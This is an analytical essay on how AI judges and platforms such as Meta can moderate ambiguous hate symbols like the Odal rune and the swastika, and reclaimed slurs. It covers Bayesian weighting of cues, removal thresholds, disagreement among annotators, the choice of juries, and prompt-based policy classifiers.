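A symbol's origin matters less than its current use. Public comments on the Oversight Board's case *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* disagreed about the Kolovrat's history. *Comments to Oversight Board* calls it an ancient Slavic symbol. Digital Rights Foundation's *New Cases Involve Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) attributes it to a Russian neo-pagan who popularised it in the early 1990s and equated it with the Nazi swastika. A judge doesn't have to resolve that dispute to know that both pagans and neo-Nazis use the Kolovrat today.

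The base rate is usually the hardest number to find. The Oversight Board suggested that Meta study how people use each symbol on its platforms, by language and region. Meta replied only that it "may consider" such research. Research datasets are a poor substitute. About 59% of the posts in Chance and Chang's audit were reclaimed uses of slurs, while *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* describes a set of tweets in which reclaimed uses were far rarer than other uses. A model that took its base rate from either set could be badly wrong about a real feed.

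### Combining the cues

The method is easiest to state in odds. The odds of hateful use are the probability that a post is hateful divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A cue's likelihood ratio is the share of hateful posts that have the cue divided by the share of harmless posts that have it. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after seeing the cue:

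posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. A likelihood ratio above 1 makes hateful use more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. If hateful and harmless posts lack a caption equally often, a missing caption has a ratio of 1, and the judge should stay at the base rate.

Suppose the post with the rune also contains an anti-migrant slogan and a picture of a rifle. The table gives invented numbers for 10,000 posts with the rune, of which 1,000 are hateful.

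| Cue | Hateful posts with it | Harmless posts with it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 20 |
| Rifle | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 540 of 9,000 (6%) | 5 |
| Both, if the cues are independent | 120 (12%) | About 11 (0.12%) | 100 |
| Both, if the cues overlap | 120 (12%) | 36 (0.4%) | 30 |

If the cues are independent, the judge can multiply their ratios. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 20 × 5, or 100 to 9, which is a probability of 0.92.

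Independence here means that, among harmless posts and among hateful posts, those with the slogan are no more likely than others to show a rifle. This is often false, because a harmless post with the slogan may well be a news report about an armed group, and such reports tend to show weapons. In the last row of the table, 20% of the harmless posts with the slogan also show a rifle, compared with 6% of all harmless posts. Once the judge has seen the slogan, the rifle multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (30% divided by 20%) instead of 5. Together the two cues multiply the odds by 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 9 and the probability falls to 0.77.

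Multiplying overlapping cues as if they were independent is the same mistake as giving one photograph several sets of points on the Tren de Aragua form. A language model that lists every suspicious detail in a post could easily make it too. It should weigh each new detail by how much it adds to the evidence already counted.

The setting can matter more than either cue. With the same overlapping cues, the probability that a post is hateful would be 0.23 where 1% of posts with the rune are hateful, and 0.97 where half are.

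### When removal is worth the risk

Let *C_fp* be the cost of removing a harmless post (a false positive) and *C_fn* the cost of leaving up a hateful one (a false negative). If a post has a probability *p* of being hateful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *C_fn*. Removal is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*)

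A platform that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss should use a threshold of 0.8. It would remove the post with the rune if the cues were independent (0.92) but leave it up if they overlapped (0.77). Two judges could therefore agree about the base rate, each cue and how bad each error is, and still reach opposite verdicts because one ignored the overlap.

The harm from a mistake varies from case to case. Missing a threat against a named person is worse than missing a vague boast, and a removal that suspends someone's account does more harm than one without a penalty. If the slogan appeared next to the address of a mosque, the platform might consider a miss as bad as a wrongful removal. The threshold would then be 0.5, and the platform should remove the post on either estimate.

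A judge should estimate how much harm a mistake would do separately from how likely the symbol is to be an attack. For its rule on attacks against beliefs and institutions, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy lists signs of danger such as an election, an ongoing conflict or recent violence against the targeted group. An election can make an ethnic slur more dangerous, so missing one would do more harm. But people also argue about politics more during a campaign, so a word like "tugeges" may be less likely to be an ethnic attack than at other times. A judge therefore shouldn't treat the election simply as evidence of hatred.

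Data can't determine how much wrongly removing a post matters compared with leaving an attack up. The platform has to decide this, and it should do so openly instead of leaving each model to apply its own weighting.

### The speaker's identity as evidence

With slurs, the writer's identity can outweigh every other cue. The annotators in Dorn and colleagues' study considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the targeted group and 82.4% harmful if the writer didn't. A judge that is unsure whether the writer is in the group should therefore also be unsure whether the post is harmful. If it gives a probability *q* to the writer being in the group, it should put the chance of harm at 0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*), which is 49% when *q* is 50% and still 36% when *q* is 70%. These rates come from unusually toxic tweets and would differ elsewhere.

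Researchers have nevertheless built systems that guess whether an author is LGBTQ. MultiPRIDE, the competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, had one track that gave entrants only the text of each tweet and another that also let them use information about the author, such as the profile description (*Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, 2026). For the second track, Tedeschini and Fasulo (*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, 2026) had a language model estimate from each tweet and bio how likely the author was to be LGBTQ. They then trained a model on those estimates and combined what it learned with a model that others had already trained to detect hate speech.

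The assumption that LGBTQ people are more likely to use these slurs in a reclaimed way is reasonable. But the identity labels were a language model's guesses, so the system could learn that model's stereotypes about how LGBTQ people write.

A user who writes "gay dad of two" in his bio has chosen to tell readers that he is gay. Names, dialect and photographs are much weaker evidence of identity. Many Black and white Americans share the same names, white teenagers borrow African American English, and a profile picture may not show the user. Even a photograph of the user can't reliably reveal sexual orientation. The mistakes would also affect some users more than others, because a gay man whose writing or appearance doesn't match the model's stereotypes would lose the protection that the rule gives him.

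Guessing a user's race or sexual orientation to judge one joke is intrusive even when the guess is right, because the platform does it without asking. In a country that punishes gay relationships, people could be in danger if those guesses leaked or the government demanded them.

Judges can often use evidence about how the speaker uses the word instead.

| Cue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
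| Self-description | A bio in which the user mentions being gay | Anyone can write one |
| First-person use | A performer applies the slur to their own walk and clothes | An abuser can pretend to be a member |
| Addressee | An affectionate greeting to a friend, who answers in kind | The affection may be sarcastic |
| Community setting | A comment on a drag venue's page | Hostile visitors comment there too |

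These cues would have been enough for most of the five posts that Meta restored after the Oversight Board asked about them. When Meta told the Board why the rap battle was allowed, it cited first-person wording such as "one of my crackers", which a judge can find in the lyrics without estimating anyone's race from the video.

"Two f-words just moved into number 12" has no cues to show whether the author is insulting new neighbors or describing himself and his husband. An earlier post in which the couple collect their keys would make the second reading almost certain.

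Abusers can imitate all four cues, which makes the cues less informative. Suppose 60% of reclaimed uses have first-person wording, compared with 3% of abusive uses. Seeing that wording then multiplies the odds that a use is reclaimed rather than abusive by 20. If abusers copy the wording until it appears in 15% of abusive uses, the multiplier drops to 4. A judge that still used 20 would overestimate those odds by a factor of five.

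Replies from people who know the speaker, or years of consistent posts, are harder to fake. But reading years of someone's posts is intrusive, so a platform should do it only when the result could change the decision.

### Between allowing and removing

A judge that can only allow or remove posts has to treat one with a 0.77 probability of being harmful the same as one with a 0.05 probability. An intermediate response avoids this. The table uses invented penalties, with a wrongful removal still four times as bad as a miss.

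| Response | Cost if the post is harmless | Cost if the post is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 10 |
| Limit reach | 10 | 4 |
| Remove | 40 | 0 |

With these values, allowing the post does the least expected harm when the probability of hateful use is below about 0.63, and removing it does the least above about 0.88. In between, the platform should leave the post up but stop recommending it. The platform would therefore stop recommending the post with the rune at 0.77 and remove it at 0.92. The overlap between the cues would still change the verdict, but misjudging it would do less damage.

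The Oversight Board proposed several such measures in an early case about COVID-19 treatments: labels with links to reliable information, limits on sharing and a lower ranking in other users' feeds. A label could also explain that a rune has both pagan and neo-Nazi uses. All of these measures have drawbacks. A notice about Nazism under a family's Diwali card would be insulting, and users may never learn that a platform has limited their reach, which makes it hard to appeal.

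Asking the user is less drastic than removing a post. Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* describes a feature that warned people when its systems were highly confident that a post might break a rule, and let them delete or rewrite it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, Meta showed the warning on more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted their posts over 20% of the time.

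That doesn't mean 20% of the warnings prevented abuse, because Meta doesn't report how many of the deleted posts broke a rule. A drag performer who deleted a harmless joke after a warning would count towards the same figure. Because the warnings depended on high confidence, the result is also weak evidence about posts whose meaning is unclear. A question would probably work better than a warning for those posts. *Comments to Oversight Board* suggests letting users supply context before Meta removes an ambiguous post.

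In its decision on "tugeges", the Oversight Board recommended warnings of this kind for hateful conduct, but noted that Meta's evidence on how well such measures worked was still tentative. Meta told the Board in February 2026 that it already had comparable features. For example, if someone reports an Instagram comment, Meta may notify its author that it could have hurt others, and the author can then delete or keep it. People can also erase a first strike by completing a short course. More than 80% of those who started the course finished it, but Meta didn't report how many started. If Meta removed a post wrongly, the course reduces the penalty but doesn't restore the post.

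Escalation is most useful near the threshold. With the costs in the table, allowing a post that has a 0.1 probability of being harmful has an expected cost of 1. At 0.8, allowing or removing the post has an expected cost of 8, and limiting its reach has an expected cost of 5.2. If a specialist's review costs 3 and nearly always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile at 0.8 but not at 0.1.

Escalation also requires someone to be available. In January 2022 Meta removed an Indian Urdu-language newspaper's report that the Taliban had announced girls' schools would reopen. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's systems put the post in a queue for likely mistakes, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers for that queue in mid-2022. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes further investment in a multi-review system meant to reduce wrongful removals,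 with the company's most specialised reviewers still handling sensitive material such as journalism and activism.

A judge can also abstain and flag the meaning as uncertain. That works well for a model that grades training data, since the developer can leave the doubtful item out. For a live post, the platform still has to decide whether people can see it in the meantime.

### Why an assistant and a classifier should act differently

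Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a pendant with an Odal rune and asks an assistant what it means. The assistant can describe the rune's history and its pagan and neo-Nazi uses without guessing what the pendant's owner believes. Refusing would withhold information the user may need to avoid unknowingly wearing a Nazi symbol.

If the user wants a poster with the rune on it, the assistant can ask what the poster is for. The user may lie, but the answer still shapes what the assistant produces. Someone who claims to be planning a pagan wedding gets a wedding invitation, which would be of little use to someone who wanted a poster for a neo-Nazi march. The assistant should ask only when the answer could change what it does. If it questioned every Hindu user who wanted a swastika on a Diwali card, it would treat them all as suspects.

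A classifier that receives one uncaptioned image has much less context. If the image has no other cues and 10% of such images are hateful in that setting, the probability that this one is hateful stays at 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.8. The classifier will also give the same verdict on every similar image. If there are 1,000 of them, allowing them leaves 100 hateful images up, and removing them takes down 900 harmless ones.

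Before settling for that choice, the platform should check whether it has more information to give the classifier. The post may have a caption or other carousel images that the classifier never received. If there is only the image, the platform could send a sample to specialists to estimate the base rate, which would improve decisions about all 1,000 images.

### Should an unclear post come down?

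Meta's rules favour removal when a post's intent is unclear. Its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy requires people who mention banned groups to make their intent clear. If they don't, Meta will "default to removing content". Its policy on slurs is milder, stating only that Meta "may" remove a post whose intention is unclear.

Any default implies a view about how bad it is to leave up a hateful picture compared with removing a harmless one. If 10% of uncaptioned pictures of a rune are hateful, removing them all makes sense only if the first mistake is more than nine times as bad as the second. Meta may believe that about symbols of violent groups, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

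Many people who commented on the Oversight Board's case about the rune and the Kolovrat wanted an even stricter rule. One anonymous commenter, who had moderated online communities for 20 years, had never seen either symbol outside academic communities except in connection with hate groups, and found it "easier and more successful" to ban the symbols than to review each case. That was probably the right policy for those communities. If nearly every use of a symbol in a forum is hateful, checking the context takes time and rarely changes the verdict. But ADL believes that harmless uses of the Odal rune are more common overall, so the moderator's experience is weak evidence about Instagram.

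Another comment, which the Oversight Board received in many nearly identical copies, argued that Meta should restrict any symbol that a hate group has adopted. It added that if Meta won't use human reviewers to assess intent, "then the policy must be simple". The copies show that a campaign had support, but they aren't independent observations about how people use the symbols. The argument about reviewers has also become weaker because language models can now read captions and conversations, which gives platforms an alternative to human review and blanket bans.

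Digital Rights Foundation wanted Meta to remove all three posts in the case, including the prints of a rune and a sword that the Board left up. It argued that the rune lost most of its plausible deniability in 2016, when a large American neo-Nazi group adopted it in place of the swastika. The group's adoption of the rune surely increased the number of hateful uses, but pagans still used it too, so the share of uses that are hateful could still be low.

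The best arguments for fixed rules are that they are consistent and leave fewer exceptions to abuse. Users can predict what a simple rule forbids, and a judge can apply it quickly. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent because avoiding such inferences reduces "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Exceptions that depend on context also attract misuse. Cohen Montemayor found Instagram accounts that posted hundreds of videos from banned groups, often with a vague caption that made them look like news. CyberWell reported 60 items to Meta through a channel for trusted partners, and Meta removed 18. Some of the other 42 may have been legitimate reporting, but that is hard to determine when the exception for news is not clearly defined.

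Fixed rules have caused many wrongful removals. Meta once treated the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever it referred to a person on the company's banned list. The word has several meanings, and Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that it might be over-enforcing against "significant amounts of speech", especially by Arabic speakers. The Intercept (2023) obtained internal material in which Meta acknowledged that its policy on dangerous organisations had removed more speech than the company intended.

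A rule against inferring intent still leaves room for subjective judgment. The two reviewers who took down the Urdu newspaper's report had to decide whether it praised the Taliban. Their guidance defined praise to include anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, which could cover an accurate report of a promise to reopen schools. Meta couldn't explain their mistake because it didn't require reviewers to record reasons. The Oversight Board worried that Meta may be removing too many posts by taking them down by default when it's unclear whether the user meant to report on a banned group.

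Contextual judgement would have saved that report, but two careful judges can weigh the same cues differently, and users can't easily know in advance which cues will count. A single model may be more consistent than thousands of reviewers, but a new version or a reworded prompt can change its verdicts.

Cohen Montemayor proposes a compromise in which fixed rules apply to combinations of cues. For example, an Odal rune with a weapon would be strong evidence of support for extremism. This is better than a rule about the rune alone, and it is still easy to apply. But the prints that the Board left up showed a rune wrapped around a sword, so applying the rule literally would have led to their removal. Cohen Montemayor nevertheless accepted Meta's reasons for keeping them.

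*Comments to Oversight Board* recommends contextual review for ambiguous posts, but removal first and an appeal afterwards for high-risk symbols outside historical settings. Relying on appeals shifts much of the burden of mistakes to users, most of whom don't appeal.

Fixed rules, with written exceptions for uses such as education and religion, are best for symbols that are almost always hateful in a given setting. Where harmless uses are common, an unclear post should normally stay up, perhaps with less reach, until the judge has evidence that it is hateful. Meta does the opposite when it removes an Odal rune posted without a caption.

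## Whose reading should count when communities disagree?

The method for weighing cues uses base rates and likelihood ratios, which come from posts that people have already labeled hateful or harmless. Labelers often disagree, even when they belong to the group that a slur targets, so whoever builds an AI judge has to decide whose labels to use.

### What 21 annotators made of 300 posts

Chance and colleagues studied disagreement within the targeted groups. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQ and women annotators labelled 100 posts for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, and seven of them also gave interviews. The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They answered the reporting question twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the targeted group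 and then that the author didn't. Chance and Chang later used the same posts to audit nine systems.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance:

α = 1 − *D_o* / *D_e*

*D_o* is how often two annotators gave the same post different labels, and *D_e* is how often two labels picked at random from the whole set would differ. Alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of annotators and allows for skipped questions. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high.

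| | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Alpha: is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Alpha: report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Alpha: report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, in-group author | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, outside author | 56% | 54% | 56% |

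The overall figures appear to be averages across all seven questions, one of which was optional, so the separate rows are more informative. Alpha can also be low when annotators agree about most posts. For the n-word with an in-group author, an alpha of 0.17 implies that two annotators disagreed about 30% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. When the author was an outsider, they disagreed about 53% of the time, slightly more than chance. This is surprising, because one might expect Black annotators to agree that outsiders shouldn't use the word.

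Chance and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees to predict whether annotators would want to report a post, then counted how often it used each feature. It used the author's assumed group most. It also often used whether the annotator found the slur derogatory and whether the author aimed it at themselves. The count exaggerates the importance of the author's group, because each post appeared twice in the data with only that feature changed. But the percentages in the table support the same conclusion. Moving the author outside the group roughly doubled how often annotators wanted to report posts with the f-word or the n-word, and raised it less for the b-word.

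Perspective's scores for attacks on identity were mostly closer to annotators' judgments when the author was assumed to be an outsider. The average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.22 for outside authors and 0.30 for in-group authors. The n-word accounts for nearly all of that difference, with a gap of 0.14 for outside authors and 0.42 for in-group authors. No post containing it scored below 0.40. The gaps for the f-word were almost equal, and the gap for the b-word was slightly smaller for in-group authors.

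The rule for counting annotators' votes also changed how accurate Perspective looked. One rule counted a post as hate speech if most annotators would report it. Under that rule, Perspective was 0.74 away from the annotators on in-group uses of the n-word, on a related measure of distance. When one annotator was enough, the distance fell to 0.27. A company could therefore make the same tool look much closer to Black users' views just by changing the voting rule.

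Chance and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work in AI, and don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. The paper gives inconsistent counts of annotators per slur. One passage lists nine for the b-word and six for each of the others, but another lists nine for the f-word. The totals in the results fit nine for the b-word.

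These limits matter less for a finding of disagreement than they would for a finding of consensus. People who share a profession are probably more alike than their communities as a whole, and they still disagreed. But some of the disagreement may come from the task, because annotators received no training and sometimes had to imagine a reclaimed use in a post where they couldn't see one.

### Disagreeing about the meaning or about the rule

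One of the posts joked about women who wanted a "lemonade moment". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé's 2016 album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. They disagreed about what the author meant, so the author could have settled it. But two people can agree that a gay man is joking with his friends and still disagree about whether a platform should allow the word he uses, and no further fact about him would settle that.

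Most datasets collect a single label, which mixes the two kinds of disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried to separate them using a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They looked at posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. These annotators had probably noticed the same insult and drawn the line in different places. The method would work less well for reclaimed slurs, because someone who hears a joke and someone who hears an attack would both highlight the slur.

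In Chen and Lee's *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), 16,221 Americans rated how toxic comments were and separately said whether a platform should remove them. Women and Asian respondents wanted more removals than men and White respondents did, although they didn't find the same comments more toxic. A developer who asks only "is this hateful?" can't tell whether annotators who disagree read a post differently or want a different rule.

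### The same memes in five countries

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement between countries. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated 300 memes from English and asked at least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to judge them. The majority verdicts of two countries matched on 74% of the memes on average, and those of the United States and India on 67%, which are the figures Kmainasi and colleagues cited. Even groups drawn at random from all five countries matched only 79% of the time.

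Only the German annotators considered a meme captioned "just in time for new year in Cologne" hateful. The caption alludes to the mass sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute about refugees. Many people elsewhere presumably missed the allusion. Between the United States and India, however, disagreement came more often from social norms or sensitivity about minorities than from missing knowledge. Seven people with ties to both countries explained the differences, and 54% of their explanations cited such norms or sensitivity. Another 31% concerned historical context or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries.

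The verdicts of the models of the time matched the American labels best in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the American labels on 76% of the English memes and the Indian labels on 63%. Writing the prompt in another country's language made little difference, and naming the country tended to make the match worse. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that country is a crude stand-in for culture, especially in a country as diverse as India.

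Their memes also came from an English-language website. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on memes from six language communities and found that translating the captions before judging them made detection worse. They conclude that models converge on Western norms, but the evidence for that is weaker, because each language had its own dataset and labels, and low scores in one language may reflect harder memes.

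### Six possible standards

The usual standard is the majority vote of all annotators. The best argument for it is that everyone has to live with the rule, so nobody's taste should count for more than anyone else's. But small groups then lose votes about words aimed at them. Chen and Lee simulated moderation teams of 20, in which one randomly chosen member decided each comment. Across four realistic mixes of moderators, including one that mirrored the US population, moderation reduced the toxicity that lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents perceived by 9–11%, compared with 14–18% for everyone else. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents received equal protection only when they made up more than about 40% of the team. The simulation measures the toxicity readers are spared but not what is lost when a harmless joke is removed, so it can't show that such a team would be better overall.

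Another standard is the majority view within the targeted group, whose members know how the word is used and bear most of the harm. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *ModelCitizens*. They collected 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half the labels from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asians.

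Suvarna and colleagues treat community members' labels as correct. On a test that used members' labels, a model trained on members' labels scored 75.2%, one trained on everyone's labels scored 74.9%, and one trained on outsiders' labels scored 72.3%. The difference between the top two scores is about two of the 669 test posts. Including members' labels clearly helped, but there is little evidence that excluding outsiders' labels helped.

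The main objection to this standard is that the group may not have a single view, as the low alphas suggest. It can also be unclear who belongs to the group. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed felt that the f-word was not theirs to use because gay men had reclaimed it. Labelling can also harm annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that it repeatedly exposes them to abuse of their own community, and recommend fair pay, free choice and mental-health support.

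A platform could instead defer to the people a post affects most. This standard counts how badly people are hurt as well as how many object, so one person's fear can outweigh a hundred people's mild approval. But removal hurts people too, and a judge can't easily check how much anyone suffers. In practice, the standard can give a veto to whoever complains most. One interviewee wondered whether sparing one person was worth harming everyone else who used the word.

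A forum's norms are a good guide to meaning, since regular members know one another and the local jokes. Members can also choose rules that suit them, so a drag performers' group needn't follow the same rules as a page for school parents. However, neo-Nazi forums have norms too. A forum's rules may also reflect its moderators more than its members. When Chen and Lee matched a team's makeup to that of Reddit's mostly male moderators, the team protected men more than women, while a team that mirrored the population protected women more.

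National law has the advantage that voters can replace the people who write it and courts can correct mistakes. It also gives platforms a published rule. But much offensive speech is legal, so the law often doesn't settle whose reading should count. A government hostile to a minority can also ban that minority's speech.

Finally, a judge can report the spread of views without giving a single verdict. This is the most honest answer when people are divided, and it suits an assistant answering a user's question about a word, but not a classifier, because a post must either stay up or come down. A platform that removes posts that 60% of annotators find hateful has still chosen a standard.

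### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for developers to choose explicitly whose judgments count. The system learns how each annotator in a dataset tends to label comments. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with equal numbers of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian jurors. For a new comment, the system picks annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would label it and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition, so the result doesn't depend on which individuals it picked. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

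The makeup of an annotator panel can matter a lot. In an invented example, a 22-year-old gay man jokingly calls his friends the f-word in a post. Suppose 25% of younger gay annotators would remove it, compared with 70% of older gay annotators and 55% of other annotators.

| Jury of 12 | Expected votes for removal | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 younger gay juror, 1 older gay juror, 10 others | 54% | Remove |
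| 6 younger and 6 older gay jurors | 48% | Leave up |
| 4 younger and 8 older gay jurors | 55% | Remove |

Replacing the general public with gay jurors reverses the verdict, and so does replacing two of the younger gay jurors with older ones. An instruction to "ask the community" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which members to ask.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. The original dataset's annotators were 74% White, and the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large on the moderators' juries. On average, these juries changed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that annotators already disagreed about.

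The method doesn't determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't deliberate, and a prediction about an older gay man is unlikely to be accurate if few older gay men annotated the dataset. The method can't be used on the many datasets that don't record who the annotators were.

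### A Diwali decoration and a divided community

Sheetal Deo, a doctor in Queens, New York, put up a decoration with a swastika and the words "Happy Diwali". Her building's board called it offensive and told her to take it down, according to South China Morning Post's *Asian faiths in America try to save sacred swastika corrupted by Hitler*. Deo told the Associated Press that having to give up or apologise for a sacred symbol was "intolerable". In the same story, which Daily Sabah also carried, Shelley Rood Wernick, whose grandparents met in a displaced persons' camp after the war, said the symbol could retraumatise Holocaust survivors.

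Suppose Deo posts a photograph of the decoration and a survivor's family sees it. The table compares that case with the young man's joke, which some older gay men reject because they remember the word being used during beatings.

| Standard | The Diwali photograph | The joke with the f-word |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | Depends on how many know the religious meaning | Straight annotators mostly decide |
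| Majority of the targeted group | Unclear whether that means Hindus or Jews | Depends on the mix of ages |
| Most affected people | Both families have a strong claim | Both generations have a claim |
| Norms of the forum | Stays up in a Hindu group, unclear elsewhere | Stays up among the friends, unclear elsewhere |
| National law | Probably stays up, even where Nazi symbols are illegal | Usually gives no answer |
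| Reported spread | No verdict | No verdict |

In both cases, the judge should first ask people who know the usage what the post means. Hindus are the best guide to what the decoration means, and the caption leaves little doubt. A survivor's granddaughter can fully accept that reading and still find the symbol painful to see. Her objection is about what the platform should allow, and she has as much right to a say in that as Deo does.

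The photograph should stay up. Removing it would deny Hindus an ordinary part of a religious festival because of a crime they didn't commit. The platform could still let the granddaughter hide swastikas from her own feed, which would barely affect Deo. A similar filter works less well for slurs. Chance and colleagues cite a study in which a participant pointed out that a setting to hide the n-word would be a problem for Black users who use it among themselves. If someone kept sending Deo's photograph to the granddaughter to upset her, those messages should come down as harassment, even though the swastika in it is religious.

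The generational conflict is partly hypothetical. Only two of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed discussed the b-word, and they said younger people were more likely to reclaim it and older people to use it as an insult. If gay men are divided about the f-word in the same way, the joke among friends should stay up. Older men could still refuse the word for themselves, whereas removing the joke would prevent the younger men from using the word at all. The platform could avoid recommending the post to strangers, since many of them would find it painful or misread it. But if the young man uses the word for an older man who has asked him to stop, the platform should remove that post, even if he means it affectionately.

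## How can sensitivity to context be trained?

Suppose a platform has decided that Sheetal Deo's Diwali photograph should stay up and that a vandal's picture of a swastika on a synagogue door should come down. It still needs a model that will make the same distinction in new posts. The easiest method is to write the decision into the prompt. The platform can also train the model on examples, or give it more information about the speaker or the symbol.

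### Writing the policy into the prompt

A platform that puts its policy in the prompt can change a rule without retraining the model, but the wording can affect verdicts unexpectedly. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini sort 2,115 requests for music playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. Average accuracy rose as they added facts and examples to the policy, though some categories gained more than others. They also compared two versions of one policy, one with different punctuation and one shortened. Their accuracy was almost equal (78.9% and 79.0%), but they led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy might therefore miss a rewording that fixed some errors but made the model start removing religious swastikas. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt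 and the reason for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open model built to read a developer's policy and a piece of content, reason in writing and return a verdict. The approach comes from an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model also reads only text, so it could judge only the caption of a swastika photograph.

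Exceptions are harder to handle than rules. A policy on swastikas needs exceptions for religion, teaching, news and protest. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 invented chatbot conversations, each with a policy, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
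|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |

A typical conversation broke about six rules, and a single mistake counted as a failure, so these figures greatly overstate how often a model would misapply one rule about swastikas. In the bottom row, which is the useful one for a platform, the model had to consider one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, and it handled exceptions nearly as well as independent rules. A platform should therefore probably give a judge looking at a swastika the swastika rule and its exceptions, not the whole rulebook.

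GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a keyword and treated a claim that the chatbot had denied, or attributed to someone else, as the chatbot's own. GPT-4 confused mention with use in the same way with counterspeech.

### A bare definition or worked cases?

A minimal policy might read "Remove hate symbols." A more detailed one would forbid swastikas that support Nazism or threaten someone, and allow religious and educational ones. It would also include examples, such as leaving up a family's picture of the swastika on their own doorstep and removing a picture of the same shape on a synagogue if the person who painted it is boasting about it.

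In Chance and Chang's audit, definitions alone did little for reclaimed slurs, but rules about scope and exceptions can help a lot. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Models given only a short definition of each category flagged far more posts than the human annotators. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, which missed most harmful posts. Gemini's precision was 0.55, so nearly half its flags were wrong. All these scores are imprecise because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful. Most of the categories were also unrelated to hate.

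Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving models past cases instead of detailed rules, using ten typical violations from each category and ten safe posts. Compared with the rules, Gemini did about as well (0.59) but at 2.7 times the cost, and several open models did worse. A few cases placed next to the exceptions they illustrate would cost much less than a hundred posts with pictures.

A judge also has to notice the exceptions written into its policy. When asked to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 together cited only 60% of the policy's 177 rules. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Models don't always report their real reasons, but a judge that applies a definition without checking its exceptions would also miss an exception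 for reclaimed slurs.

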